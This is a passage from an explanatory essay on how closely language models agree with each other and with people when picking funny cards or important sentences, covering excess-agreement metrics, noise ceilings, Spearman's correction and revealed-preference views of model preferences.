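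They then set aside 147 of these hands and asked Claude to choose again under different instructions. When Claude picked the card it found funnier, it matched GPT-4o on only one hand, or 0.7%. It matched on 19.0% when asked to predict an unnamed judge's choice and on 25.9% when told the judge was GPT-4o, both below the 50% that coin flips would give. After seeing GPT-4o's choices on the other 97 hands, Claude correctly predicted 72.8% of the 147, and 82.3% when it also saw GPT-4o's reasons.

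Claude learned to predict GPT-4o's choices on new hands, so those choices very likely follow some pattern. But Winter and Lakhany selected hands on which the two models disagreed, so their result doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

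## What happened when eighteen models picked the important sentences?

Glasp, a platform where people highlight passages on web pages, can provide a measure of how often people agree with each other, which the card game lacked. *Trait, Not State* (2026), a study of Glasp's long-term users, reports over a million registered user records. On popular pages, a dozen or more people have highlighted the same text. Nakayashiki and Watanabe, who both work for Glasp, used these highlights in their July 2026 preprint to compare agreement between models with agreement between readers on the same documents.

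The researchers collected 2,523 sets of Glasp highlights on 120 public documents from 78 websites. The readers had highlighted for their own reasons, such as remembering or quoting a passage, and nobody paid them or told them what mattered. The researchers see this as an advantage over laboratory studies, because people following the same instructions may agree more than people just reading. The sets are anonymous, so a few heavy users could account for many of them. Readers could also have copied each other, but Glasp hides other people's highlights by default, and the researchers assume that few users turn them on.

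The eighteen models came from eleven companies in three countries and ranged from small 2024 models to the leading models of 2026. Each model received the document as a list of numbered sentences and ranked them all by importance. The researchers kept the top fifth of each ranking, which is 14 sentences for a document of the median length, 70 sentences.

To compare sets of equal size, the researchers dropped readers who had highlighted fewer than 14 sentences and randomly drew 14 sentences from each reader who had highlighted more. Only 19.4% of the readers' sets were large enough, and the main comparison uses the 90 documents with at least two such sets.

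### Subtracting the effect of position and length

On a median document, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 of their 14 sentences, or 62.3%. Some of this overlap is expected because all the models tended to pick longer sentences and sentences near the start of a document. Given the positions and lengths of the two models' picks, the expected overlap was 42.0%. Two random sets would share about 20%, and position and length add the other 22 points.

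To estimate this expected overlap, the researchers list possible substitutes for each sentence that either model picked. A substitute must be close to the original both in the document and in a ranking of the document's sentences by length. In each case, close means within a tenth of the total number of sentences, which is seven places either way in a document of 70. They then redraw each model's whole set from these lists many times.

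If p_s is the share of the first model's redraws that include sentence s, and q_s is the share for the second model, two independent redraws have Σ_s p_s q_s sentences in common on average. With b sentences in each set,

excess agreement = (sentences shared − Σ_s p_s q_s) / b

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7 sentences where position and length predict 5.9, so their excess agreement is (8.7 − 5.9) / 14, or about 0.20. Two readers shared 4.1 sentences where position and length predict 3.5, so their excess agreement is about 0.04.

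The researchers report getting the redrawing wrong twice before this version. They first added up each pick's chance of landing on sentence s, when they needed the chance that at least one pick landed there. If two picks each have a 1/7 chance, the sum is 0.286, but the probability that at least one lands on s is 1 − (6/7)² = 0.265. Across a whole document, this made the two models' expected overlap almost one sentence too high, so their excess agreement was too low.

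The next version redrew each pick separately, so two picks could land on the same sentence and shrink the set. The models' redrawn sets kept 91% and 92% of their original size, while those of a simple program that always takes the opening sentences kept 79%. Smaller sets overlap less, so the expected overlap was too low, especially for choosers whose picks cluster. The researchers noticed the problem because the opening-sentences program seemed to agree with a random chooser, which is impossible.

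In the final version, which never draws a sentence twice, all six pairs that include a random chooser score within 0.006 of zero. Ten pairs of traditional sentence-picking methods, which involve no language model, score between −0.011 and 0.011, so two mechanical procedures don't automatically agree.

The width of the window for stand-ins is still a judgment call. Halving it lowers the two models' excess agreement to 0.083 and the readers' to 0.015. Doubling it raises them to 0.317 and 0.064. The models' figure is about five times the readers' at each width, so the ratio is more informative than either number.

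### Models and readers on one scale

The last column below converts excess agreement into extra sentences shared, out of 14, beyond what position and length predict.

| Comparison | Excess agreement | Extra sentences shared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash (the closest pair) | 0.289 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 and a second run of itself | 0.272 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 | 2.8 |
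| The two readers who agreed most on each document | 0.146 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o and a second run of itself | 0.101 | 1.4 |
| The median pair of models | 0.093 | 1.3 |
| Two readers | 0.040 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed with each other more than the best-matched readers on each document did, even though picking the best match after the fact inflates the readers' measured agreement.

But agreement between these two models was unusually high, above that of 93% of the 153 pairs. A typical pair agreed about 2.3 times as much as two readers did. For 99 pairs, the whole 95% interval was above the interval for readers. Another 28 pairs agreed less than two readers did.

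### Larger and newer models agreed more

The median agreement between two small models was 0.041, almost the same as between two readers. Between two frontier models, the most capable kind, it was 0.164. Company and country mattered less than whether the models were small or frontier. Pairs that differed in company, country, size and whether their weights were public still had a median of 0.105.

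Some of the small models sometimes returned the sentences in their original order instead of ranking them. Llama 3.1 8B did this on 22% of its documents, and three other models did it on 12% to 16%. A set made up of the opening sentences has an excess agreement of about zero with any other set, so these failures lower the small models' scores without showing which sentences the models favor when they do rank them.

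Agreement also rose with release date, from a median of 0.056 between pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 between pairs of 2026 models. The panel can't separate age from capability, because four of its five 2024 models had public weights and none was a frontier model, while five of its six 2026 models were closed and three were frontier models. The trend is similar among models of the same type, but these groups contain between one and ten pairs. For example, agreement between frontier models rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026.

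Before running the panel, Nakayashiki and Watanabe listed results that would suggest something was wrong with their comparison. One was any pair of models agreeing with each other at least as much as GPT-5.4 agrees with itself. The two Gemini models did, scoring 0.289 against GPT-5.4's 0.272. But this was a poor test because it compared agreement between two Google models with the self-consistency of an OpenAI model, and the difference is small enough to be sampling error.

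After the researchers finished the analysis, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and three variants of GPT-5.6, which allowed a better test. The researchers made four predictions about these models before running them, and two were right. The new models agreed strongly with three of the panel's frontier models (median 0.224), and none agreed with readers detectably more than readers agree with each other.

The researchers also predicted that the three GPT-5.6 variants would agree with each other at 0.250 or more, but the median was 0.204. This is 78% of the variants' average agreement with themselves, close to the 75% for GPT-5.4 paired with Claude Opus 5, a competing model. The other wrong prediction was that agreement would keep rising with each release. It stayed roughly flat, although a few months of releases from one company are weak evidence about a two-year trend.

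### How well did the models match readers?

The preprint's title, *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, understates how well the models agreed with readers. Their agreement with readers ranged from 0.006 for Granite 4.1 8B to 0.047 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while agreement between two readers was 0.040. Four of the eighteen models scored above 0.040, though none clearly so. The best models therefore matched a reader about as well as another reader did.

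The same researchers reached a similar result in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*. They measured how many of the crowd's favorite sentences a reader or model kept, compared with similar sentences that were not crowd favorites. A single reader, left out of the crowd, scored 0.182. GPT-5.4 scored 0.184 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.230.

A predictor can match readers more often than they match each other if it draws on many readers' choices. Suppose each reader of a page highlights one sentence, and 40% highlight the main claim while the rest each highlight a different sentence. Two readers match about 16% of the time, since both must choose the main claim. A predictor that always picks the main claim matches 40% of readers. Each reader's choice reflects both shared judgment and personal quirks, and combining many readers' choices cancels out the quirks.

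Nakayashiki and Watanabe tested this by leaving out one reader of a document, combining the other readers' choices, and comparing the result with the left-out reader's choices. The test disproved a claim from their earlier draft that no model could agree with readers more than readers agree with each other. On the 71 documents with at least three suitable readers, the consensus scored 0.050 against the left-out reader, while two individual readers scored 0.036 against each other. On the 15 documents with enough readers for larger groups, the score leveled off near 0.056 with a consensus of six readers.

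If 0.056 is the limit, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% of it, GPT-5.4 reached 58% and the median model 37%. These percentages are rough because the limit comes from only 15 documents, the models' scores come from a larger set, and the highest of the eighteen scores is probably partly due to luck.

Agreement with readers also rose, from 0.013 for the 2024 models to 0.037 for the 2026 models, almost the same proportional increase as for agreement between models. The best models' agreement with readers is now close to its limit, while two frontier models already agree with each other several times more than that limit.

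It isn't clear what kind of sentence the models prefer. Sentences that only models picked were about 20 characters longer than those only readers picked, and came earlier in the document. After controlling for position and length, the researchers found that none of eleven other features, such as the use of the first person, clearly separated the two groups.

### Earlier studies of what models find important

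Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied the same question through summaries. They asked thirteen models to summarize medical abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts, with limits ranging from 10 to 200 words. A shorter limit forces a model to leave more out, so the shortest summaries show what it treats as most important. The researchers checked which factual claims each summary contained. Repeated summaries by the same model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and different models were largely consistent with each other.

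Eighteen experts then rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions, such as what a medical trial's main treatment was. Their ratings correlated weakly with what the models put in their summaries, at 0.25 to 0.35 for the six models reported in detail. Randomly assembled summaries scored 0.22, so the models barely did better than chance on this measure.

The experts didn't agree much with each other either. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings but only 0.16 for astrophysics, with an average of about 0.37 across the four document types. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the questions directly, its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53. As with the highlights, a model's agreement with people can look low and still be as high as people's agreement with each other.

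Trienes and colleagues measured agreement between models on claims but agreement between experts on ratings, so they couldn't tell which was higher. The highlighting study's main advance is measuring both on the same scale.

In *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven models again resembled each other more than they resembled older summarization methods. Summaries written by people fell between the two groups. The models also clustered by family, particularly on news articles, whereas Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family effect.

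### Is the comparison with readers fair?

Some possible problems turned out to be minor. Readers made their highlights over about seven years, and some pages may have changed before the models read them in 2026. If such changes had lowered agreement between readers, agreement should have been lowest on documents with highlights spread over many years, but it was slightly higher on those documents. Leaving out any one website barely changed the gap between models and readers. The two models agreed with each other more than the readers did on 79 of the 90 documents.

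The models might also have seen the highlights during training, since Glasp publishes popular ones on pages that search engines can index. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* tests this by splitting the documents by the age of their highlights. If the models had memorized highlights, both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 should have done better on the older half, but only GPT-5.4 did. This is a weak test, because a page can be much older than its highlights.

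The readers' "self-agreement" is more misleading. Nakayashiki and Watanabe report it as 0.239, close to GPT-5.4's 0.272, but they calculated it by comparing two random draws from each reader's single set of highlights. No reader read anything twice. If a reader highlighted M sentences and each draw takes b of them, the draws overlap by b/M on average. The median reader highlighted 1.52 times as many sentences as a draw requires, so the draws overlap by about 66%. A reader who highlighted exactly 14 sentences would match themselves perfectly, even if they would highlight different ones a week later.

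The researchers acknowledge that this makes 0.239 an upper bound. The true figure could be much lower. Agreement between two readers is only about 16% of 0.239, so it is probably a larger share of true self-agreement. *Part II. The reliability of people in selecting sentences* (Resnick, 1961) found low reliability even within one person and suggested that an article may have many equally representative sets of sentences.

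The random draws also make agreement between readers look lower than it is. The researchers kept each model's top 14 sentences but a random 14 of each reader's highlights, because readers don't rank their highlights. If a reader marked 25 sentences, the draw may have left out their favorites. Glasp's data adds to this problem, since highlighting a paragraph counts as choosing every sentence in it.

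To make the treatment equal, the researchers took as many of each model's top sentences as a given reader had highlighted, then drew the final set from those at random. This lowered agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from 0.203 to 0.122, which halved the gap with readers. They also grouped pairs of readers by how many more sentences they had highlighted than the set required:

| Highlights compared with the number needed | Documents | Two readers | Two models treated the same way |
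|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 37 | 0.054 | 0.204 |
| 1.25 to 1.75 times | 42 | 0.048 | 0.098 |
| 1.75 to 2.5 times | 31 | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| More than 2.5 times | 11 | 0.000 | −0.003 |

The top row is the fairest comparison because the random draw discards little from either side. In that row, the models still agreed almost four times as much as the readers did. In the bottom row, the draw discards so much that no measurable agreement remains.

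The models may have agreed more than the readers because every model was told to rank sentences by importance, while the readers received no instruction. Some readers may have wanted a quotation and others a fact for work. The researchers can't rule this out. An instruction alone doesn't make people agree, though. In *The formation of abstracts by the selection of sentences*, Rath, Resnick and Savage (1961) had people select sentences, and their choices varied less than chance would predict but far more than those of programs that looked for frequent words. People and programs agreed very little with each other, and the programs' close agreement is an early example of machines matching because they follow a similar shallow rule.

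Nakayashiki and Watanabe tried to measure how much a shared goal matters. They asked one model to rank sentences by importance in one run and to predict what a reader would highlight in another. Its picks in the two runs agreed only 39% as much as picks from two runs with the same goal. When they reworded the instruction but kept the goal, the figure was 91%. The system message and the answer format also changed with the goal, and the picks made under the new goal matched real readers less well, so the drop doesn't reflect the change of goal alone. They decided to report the result as a percentage only after seeing the data.

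Neither the random draw nor the change of goal alone closes the gap between the models' agreement and the readers', but the researchers didn't test them together. If different goals cut agreement between two models as much as they cut one model's agreement with itself, the 0.122 from the random-draw test would fall to about 0.05, barely above the readers' 0.040. That may be too large a correction, since nobody knows how much the readers' goals differed. A direct test would give people the models' instruction and ask them to rank every sentence.

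## How closely could any model match people's choices?

Claude Opus 4.5 picked the same card as the player in about 18% of rounds, which may be close to the highest rate it could have reached. If two players given the same cards would have matched in only 12% of rounds, a model as self-consistent as Claude couldn't have matched a player in more than about 20%. This limit depends on the model's self-consistency, how often players agree with each other, and the number of options.

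### Deriving the limit

On a slate with K options, let q_k be the probability that the model picks option k, and h_k the probability that a random person picks it. The earlier formulas then give self-consistency S, human-human agreement H and human-model agreement A:

S = Σ_k q_k²

H = Σ_k h_k²

A = Σ_k q_k h_k

Now subtract 1/K from every probability, which leaves the amount by which each option is above or below an even share. Since each set of probabilities adds up to 1, the three sums become

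Σ_k (q_k − 1/K)² = S − 1/K

Σ_k (h_k − 1/K)² = H − 1/K

Σ_k (q_k − 1/K)(h_k − 1/K) = A − 1/K

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, states that for any two lists of numbers, Σ x_k y_k is at most √(Σ x_k² × Σ y_k²). Applied to these lists, it gives

A − 1/K ≤ √((S − 1/K)(H − 1/K))

The two sides are equal only if the model favors and avoids the same options as people do, in the same proportions.

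Suppose a model picks from three cards with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while people pick them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Then S is 0.54, H is 0.38 and the limit on A is 0.432. A itself is 0.35 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.43, so this model matches people almost as often as the limit allows.

The inequality also holds for averages over many slates. Let s_t and h_t be the amounts by which S and H exceed 1/K on slate t. Because the inequality holds on every slate, the average of A − 1/K can't exceed the average of √(s_t h_t). Applying Cauchy-Schwarz again, now across slates, shows that this average can't exceed the square root of the product of the average s_t and the average h_t. If slates differ in their number of options, the researcher subtracts each slate's own 1/K before averaging.

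All three rates must come from the same slates, and the people in H must come from the same population as the people in A. The choices must also be independent. If players copied each other, H would be too high, and if the model had seen a player's pick during training, A could exceed the limit. The model also must not know anything about the particular person, since someone who knew a player well might predict that player's picks far better than a stranger. Sampling error can also make the measured rates break the inequality slightly.

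### What the card game's 18% could mean

Claude's self-consistency in the card game was 0.598, and each slate had ten cards. If H were 12%, the limit on how often Claude could match players would be 0.1 + √(0.498 × 0.02), or about 20%. If H were 15%, it would be about 26%. For Claude to match players 18% of the time, H would have to be at least 0.1 + 0.08² / 0.498, or about 11.3%.

The last column below shows the ceiling, the highest rate any predictor could reach without knowing who the player is. We calculate it by setting S to 1.

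| If two players matched | Claude's limit | How far 18% is from chance to that limit | Ceiling for any predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3% | 18% | about 100% | 21% |
| 12% | 20% | 80% | 23% |
| 15% | 26% | 51% | 31% |
| 25% | 37% | 29% | 47% |

In the top row, Claude shares the players' taste almost perfectly, and only randomness and disagreement among the players keep its match rate down to 18%. In the bottom row, Claude's taste is mostly different from theirs. The observed 18% fits both rows, and Fettach and colleagues can't distinguish between them because they have only one player per round. Their boosted trees matched players 19.8% of the time, so the ceiling for any model is probably at least that high, but nobody knows how much higher.

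Claude's inconsistency has a fairly small effect on its limit. If H were 12%, perfect self-consistency would raise the limit from 20% to 23%. Disagreement between players would account for most of the gap between 20% and 100%.

Measuring H wouldn't be very hard. If a second player from the same website saw each of the 4,947 slates, the two players' match rate would have a 95% interval of about ±1 percentage point. If H came out at 15%, Claude would be between 46% and 57% of the way from chance to its limit. If H came out at 12%, the range would be from 67% to over 100%, because small errors matter a lot when H is so close to chance. Researchers would then need more slates or more players per slate. They should also shuffle the cards separately for each player, so that shared position biases don't raise H.

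People agree closely on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers written by language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. If a model acting as judge disagrees substantially with raters like these, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the main reason.

### Spearman's correction for unreliable measurements

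The psychologist Charles Spearman published a version of this idea in 1904. Suppose a researcher measures two traits with noisy tests. The noise weakens the correlation between the scores, so the traits look less related than they are. Spearman's correction estimates the correlation without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

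A test's reliability is roughly its correlation with a repeat of itself. The correction assumes that the errors in the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the traits the tests measure.

Applying the same division to choices gives

(A − 1/K) / √((S − 1/K)(H − 1/K))

If every slate has the same number of options, this ratio is exactly the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's across all options on all slates. It can't be more than 1, which is the limit derived above. Self-consistency acts as a measure of the model's reliability, and human-human agreement acts as a measure of how reliably one person's choice indicates what people in general choose.

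Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, applied Spearman's idea to the labels people give to data. They collected four million judgments from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur of facial expressions in the same videos. To compare two cities, they extended Cohen's kappa so that each pair of raters has one person from each city. They then divided the result by the square root of the product of the two cities' internal agreement.

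The division matters because raters within a single city often disagree. If two groups had the same mixture of opinions, but members of the same group agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.3, members of different groups would also agree at 0.3. That low figure could be mistaken for a difference between the groups, but the division corrects it to 1. On the facial-expression data, Wong and colleagues' corrected measure had a correlation of 0.99 with Spearman's correction.

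They also object to the common rule that labels are unreliable if kappa is below 0.6. In the earlier work they cite, agreement on whether online comments are toxic was 0.2 to 0.4. A fixed threshold would reject most such data even if raters disagree because they hold different opinions.

### Why human-human agreement isn't the ceiling

High self-consistency raises the limit on human-model agreement, but it doesn't mean that the model is close to that limit. For example, a model that always picks the same card, one that nobody else would choose, is perfectly self-consistent but never matches anyone.

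Human-human agreement doesn't set the ceiling directly either, as the readers' consensus in the highlighting study showed. The same rate of agreement can go with different ceilings. If five of the ten cards are equally popular and nobody picks the other five, two people match 20% of the time, and no predictor can do better than that. If instead 40% of people pick the geese and the rest spread their picks evenly over the other nine cards, two people still match 20% of the time, but a predictor that always picks the geese matches 40% of people.

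In general, if m is the share of people who pick the most popular option, then

H ≤ m ≤ √H

The first part holds because each h_k² is at most m × h_k, and the h_k add up to 1. The second holds because m² is one of the terms in H. Both parts also hold for averages over slates. With ten options and an H of 20%, always picking the most popular card would match people's choices between 20% and 45% of the time. Setting S to 1 in the earlier inequality lowers the upper limit to 40%, which the example with the geese reaches.

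Researchers usually don't know which option is most popular in the whole population, so they estimate the ceiling from a sample. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, did this with 100 people in groups of ten. Each person saw pairs of sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in the world. The researchers then calculated a lower and an upper noise ceiling.

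The lower version is the average accuracy of predicting each person's choice from the majority vote of the other nine. A predictor that knew the whole population's majority should do at least as well, since the majority of nine people sometimes differs from the majority of the population. The upper version includes the person's own vote in the majority. No predictor that gives one answer per pair can match those ten people more often, because the majority answer is the one most of them gave.

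Suppose 60% of the population prefers one sentence of a pair, so the true ceiling is 60%. The majority among nine random people will match the population's only about 73% of the time, so the lower noise ceiling averages 55%. The upper one averages 65% because it follows whichever way the ten people happen to lean. Larger groups bring both closer to 60%. The same effect explains why the consensus in the highlighting study predicted a left-out reader better when it included more readers.

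Golan and colleagues used the lower noise ceiling to attribute some disagreements between models and people to the models. They compared nine older language models, including GPT-2. On random pairs of ordinary sentences, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. On pairs of ordinary sentences chosen because two models strongly disagreed about them, six of the nine fell clearly below the lower ceiling. When the researchers altered sentences to make the models disagree, every model except GPT-2 fell below it, so people's choices on these pairs had a pattern that those models missed.

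Split-half reliability, a different statistic, measures how stable people's average preferences are. The researcher splits people's judgments into two random halves, works out the average preferences in each, and correlates the results. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people want advertisements to appear in chatbot replies, reports correlations of 0.966 without a label on the advertisement and 0.975 with one, but notes that these figures "do not define a human performance ceiling". They are easy to mistake for one because averaging hides individual disagreement. Even if two people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.2, the averages of two groups of 150 people would have a correlation of about 0.97. A model could match the average almost perfectly and still often be wrong about what one person wants.

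### Comparing two models without the sampling noise

The same division works for two models, with the second model's self-consistency in place of H. In the card game, the closest pair of models matched on 44.9% of rounds. If each had a self-consistency of 60%, which is close to the measured figure for most of the five, the result is

(0.449 − 0.1) / √((0.60 − 0.1)(0.60 − 0.1)) ≈ 0.70

The correlation between the two models' choice probabilities was about 0.70. For the most distant pair it was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on which two models they were. A correlation of 0.70 means that cards one model picks often tend to be cards the other picks often, with plenty of exceptions. It doesn't mean that the models have the same favorite card on 70% of slates.

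The correction can make a large difference. In the earlier temperature example with four cards, a model at temperature 0.5 and a copy of it at temperature 2 would match only about 42% of the time, although they score the cards identically. The corrected figure is 0.91. It falls short of 1 because temperature changes the shape of the distribution as well as the amount of randomness.

The 75% that Nakayashiki and Watanabe report for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 is a rougher comparison, because it uses only GPT-5.4's self-agreement, which is 0.272. A version of Spearman's correction would also need Claude Opus 5's self-agreement. If that were 0.22, the figure would rise to about 83%. Calculating excess agreement also involves removing the effects of position and length, which is more complicated than subtracting 1/K, so the inequality may not hold exactly for excess agreement.

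### How often do people repeat their own choices?

Two people may pick different cards because their tastes differ, or because neither has a firm favorite and each would pick differently on another day. A model that knew a person's taste could account for only the first cause. Suppose two players pick the same card 15% of the time, but a player who sees the same cards again repeats their pick 60% of the time. A model that knows nothing about the player could then predict at most 31% of picks. The ceiling for a model that knows each player's taste perfectly is somewhere between 60% and 77%.

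*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that people can be expected to agree with themselves even on matters where they can't be expected to agree with each other, such as favorite ice cream flavors. But in Resnick's 1961 study, people selecting important sentences were not very reliable at repeating their own selections.

More recent studies mostly ask people to rate or label things instead of picking from a slate:

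| Study | What people judged again | Agreement with their earlier judgments |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) | How similar two replies are, from 1 to 5 | Same rating in 67% to 79% of cases |
| *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) | Ambiguous images of events | Correlation of 0.79 |
| *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) | The topic of a news article | 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
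| *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) | Errors in Italian descriptions of video clips | Kappa of 0.19 to 0.66, depending on the error |

The rates of 67% to 79% in the top row come from only 24 repeated judgments for each kind of similarity, so the true rates could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower. No rating moved by more than one point, though, even after a long delay and with the two replies in reverse order. The news-topic figure comes from one person. GPT-4o scored 0.93 on the same test, but judging a news article's topic depends much less on taste than judging a joke.

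People can be inconsistent about fairly factual questions too. When experts checked audio descriptions for errors twice, their lowest kappa, 0.19, was for whether a description had left out a character's name. They may have missed some errors on one viewing and noticed them on the other.

In the study of ambiguous images, different people's scores had a correlation of 0.67, while the same person's scores on two occasions had a correlation of 0.79. Dividing the first correlation by the second, using Spearman's correction, gives an estimate of about 0.85 for the correlation between different people if everyone had been perfectly consistent. So roughly half of the gap between 0.67 and 1 came from people disagreeing with themselves. This is only an estimate, because the self-consistency figure comes from the six people who had scored the most images, and they may not be typical.

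The correction fails when its assumptions are false. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people re-rated the subjectivity of various texts. Their new ratings had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, which was higher than either person's correlation with their own first ratings. That shouldn't happen if each person's errors are random and nothing changes between rounds. But the researchers had chosen many of the texts because the first ratings were far apart, so those ratings probably had unusually large errors. The two people may also have changed how they used the scale.

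In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the study whose task is closest to choosing a funny card, ten people chose between the same pairs of chatbot replies twice, three days apart. When they had called one reply only "slightly better", they were so inconsistent about which one they preferred that the researchers excluded those judgments when testing models. A slate of ten cards probably has many near-ties like this.

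Memory makes human and model self-consistency hard to compare. A person may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, while a fresh run of a model has no access to its earlier answer. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this problem, but it also gives the person's taste more time to change, whereas a fixed version of a model keeps the same weights between runs.

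## Does high self-consistency show that a model has a preference?

Suppose a model picks the option with forty geese on every run, whatever order the researcher presents the options in. On one influential view in economics, a preference is just a consistent pattern of choices like this.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices and drop all reference to mental states. By this definition, someone who takes tea when coffee is available prefers tea, whatever their mental state. Ken Binmore, a later economist, denied that preferences cause choices. He held that they only summarize a pattern in which a person chooses as if following a ranking.

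This as-if view suits language models because it lets researchers study their preferences without deciding whether they have minds. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of twenty models from ten providers, treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that when a model has to answer with a single token, the formula that turns its scores into probabilities is the same one the economist Daniel McFadden used in 1972 to model people's choices, where each option's score represents its value to the chooser. If the token for the geese has the highest score, the model chooses as if it valued the geese most.

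### The as-if view also requires a ranking

Suppose the model sees two cards at a time and always picks the geese over the tax inspector, the tax inspector over the groom, and the groom over the geese. Its self-consistency is 100% on all three pairs, but no ranking of the cards fits its choices.

The traditional objection to such a cycle is that it costs money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a stamp collector with cyclic preferences pays 10 cents each time she swaps a stamp for one she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that more capable models have fewer cycles.

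A model could also pick the geese over the tax inspector when those are the only options, but pick the tax inspector when the groom is added. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. Replicates can't reveal either kind of inconsistency, because they repeat the same slate. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases fits some scale of value exactly when it satisfies a broader condition that rules out such conflicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that Afriat's theory is about a buyer choosing within a budget, a situation that a prompt only loosely resembles, and that results for language models vary with the prompt, the model and the subject.

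The as-if view also needs a description of the options. A model that always takes the third card has a firm preference among positions, even though its choices among jokes are random. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) defends a behavioral reading of preference but accepts that it needs a limited appeal to mental states to settle which options the agent is choosing between. For a language model, the question is whether it is choosing between ten jokes or between the numbers 1 to 10. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates coherence about economic content from indifference to irrelevant features, such as an option's position. In its tests, models' sensitivity to position tended to correlate with their sensitivity to which other options were on the menu.

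### What more demanding views require

Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that most philosophers who work on decision theory reject the behavioral reading. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the main alternative, mentalism. They compare preferences to electrons, which are real and explain what people observe, even though nobody sees them directly.

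One argument for mentalism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A student might choose a law degree because she enjoys law or because she believes it will make her rich, and we can't tell which from the choice alone. A model might pick the geese because it prefers absurd jokes or because it predicts that the person asking does. Some mentalists also hold that machines have no states of mind and therefore no preferences. If they are right, self-consistency can't show that a model has a preference, however high it is.

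Functionalists take a middle position. They identify a preference by its role in evaluating options and motivating action, so a machine could have one. The philosopher Don Ross counts preferences as real if they help explain and predict behavior in ways that nothing else already does. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a related definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The paper concludes that almost all the theories it considers allow AI agents built on language models to have desires.

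On Stalnaker's definition, picking the geese a hundred times from the same ten cards is weak evidence of a taste for absurd jokes. A model with that taste should also pick absurd cards from other slates, and perhaps write absurd jokes when asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists four signs of a genuine preference in the people whose judgments companies use to train models. Their answers should be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, predict what they choose, and fit their related attitudes. Self-consistency resembles the first sign but is little evidence of the other three.

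### A task where researchers can calculate what a good choice is

In *Consistency Without Alignment*, Huynh (2026) tested whether models that respond reliably to a question are responding to what the question is about. The task is based on a board game. One player knows a secret pair of objects, one from each of two lists of ten, and has to help another player identify the pair. The first player can send only one description from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football".

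In one item, the pair is a grapefruit and a faucet, and the menu has six sizes. Huynh uses people's ratings of an object's size to measure how well a description fits it. The fit is 1 if the size is within the description's range and falls toward zero as the size moves further outside that range. A pair's fit is the lower of its two objects' fits. The football description has a fit of 1.00 for this pair, while "about the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of 0.58.

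But the football description also covers 468 of the 1,118 objects in Huynh's collection, while the egg description covers 231. The egg is therefore the more informative message for this item. If the other player considers all 100 possible pairs equally likely at first, the probability they give the true pair after reading a description is

probability of the true pair = fit to the true pair / sum of the fits to all 100 pairs

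Huynh rescales this probability so that, on each item, the least informative description scores 0 and the most informative scores 1. The main analysis uses 125 items on which the best-fitting description isn't the most informative one. On these items, always sending the most informative description scores 1.000, always sending the best-fitting one averages 0.691, and choosing at random averages 0.459.

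Huynh tested seven open-weight models: four Qwen3 models, two Qwen3 base models (which have had no training to follow instructions), and OLMo-2-7B. Each model was tested with three rules for converting token probabilities into a choice, giving 21 combinations.

All 21 models' choices depended on the item. Huynh tested this by showing each item with the menu in two orders and measuring how often the model chose the same description both times. Huynh then subtracted the agreement expected from how often the model chose each description overall. Without this subtraction, a model that chose "football" 93% of the time, whatever the item, would score about 87% for consistency. The remaining consistency was between 2.4 and 26 percentage points.

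Yet Huynh could not distinguish 8 of the 21 combinations from random choice on informativeness. One of the eight was the 8-billion-parameter base model under one rule. It was among the four most responsive combinations, at 21.6 points, but its informativeness was only 0.022 above random. In five combinations, the model sent descriptions that fit the objects worse than random descriptions would.

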